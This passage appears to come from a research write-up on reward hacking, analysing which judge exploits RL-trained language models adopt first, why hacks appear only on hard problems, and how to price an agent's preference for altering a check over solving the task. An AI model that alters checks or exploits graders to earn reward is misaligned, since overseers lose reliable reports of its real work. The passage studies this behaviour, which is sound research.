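This is strong evidence that the first exploit depends on both how often the model tries it and how often it works. The 12 main runs started from three fine-tuned models, so they are not 12 independent tests, but the six later runs used new models. The researchers also blocked one exploit in each of four repeated runs, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of them.

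In four of the two-type runs, the exploit that won early was more common at the start, but the judge accepted it less often than the other type. In three of these runs, the other type had replaced it by step 300. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's comparison of rewards within groups. In one pairing, the judge accepted the early winner 61 per cent of the time and its rival 90 per cent. Once the early winner filled most of each group, the average reward was close to 0.61, so the rival scored above average whenever it appeared. The rival could then take over as long as the model still produced it occasionally. An agent could therefore appear to prefer one exploit when tested at step 100 and the other at step 300.

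The model used exploits only on hard problems. On easy ones, it earned so much reward from correct answers that training reinforced accepted exploits much less. In an experiment on easy problems, an agent might therefore never hack, so the results would not show which hack it would choose.

These runs compare two parts of learnability. If every solution always earned full reward, the acceptance rates would be equal and exposure would reduce to starting frequency. The experiment wasn't designed to test effort, description length or policy complexity. But the responses ranged from one to 1,000 characters, so it would be worth checking whether length improves the predictions.

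### Measuring a preference by its price

An agent's choice between two equally rewarded solutions shows which one it prefers but not how strongly. Researchers can raise the reward for the less-used solution in successive training runs until the agent uses both equally often. The extra reward needed to reach that point measures the strength of the preference.

Suppose an agent alters the check when altering it and solving the problem both earn 1, but solves the problem when solving earns 1.2. Several theories can explain why the agent switches when the difference in reward is 0.2, but they make different predictions about what would change this threshold.

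| Account | Why the switching point is 0.2 | Change to the experiment | New switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Solving takes 2,000 more tokens, at 0.0001 each | Halve the difference in tokens | 0.1 |
| Policy compression | Solving uses 10 more bits, at 0.02 each | Double the number of problems, which adds 1 bit | 0.22 |
| Starting probability with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ | Altering the check starts out 50 times as common, and $0.05 \ln 50 \approx 0.2$ | Seed both solutions equally | 0 |

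For the first two accounts, the first measurement only sets the weight given to each token or bit. The second measurement tests these accounts, because that weight is now fixed. Without a KL penalty, the switching point may also depend on how long training lasts, since an agent can take a very long time to move from a common solution to a slightly better but rare one.

A switching point can also measure something other than a preference, as Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows with a small gridworld built for teaching. The agent can reach a goal worth 10 in eight moves or fall into a pit in four, and either ends the episode. Every other move costs 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.95. At the start, the goal is worth

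$$0.95^7 \times 10 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) \approx 6.38$$

The same calculation for a pit with reward $R$ gives about $0.857R - 0.285$. The two returns are equal when $R$ is about 7.77, so an agent that maximised its return would switch to the pit only when $R$ is higher than that.

Jueng set the pit's reward to 5, which makes falling in worth only 4.0 at the start. The trained agents still went to the pit in all ten runs. Every training episode had ended in a pit, so the agents had little chance to discover that the goal was worth more. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show that they would give up more than a third of their return to save four moves.

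In a world this small, comparing the agent with the best possible policy reveals the mistake. Nobody can calculate the best policy for a language model, but researchers could instruct the model to use each solution in turn and measure the average reward. They could also count how often the model tried each solution during training. If it hardly ever tried the one with the higher average reward, the switching point would mostly reflect how hard that solution was to find.
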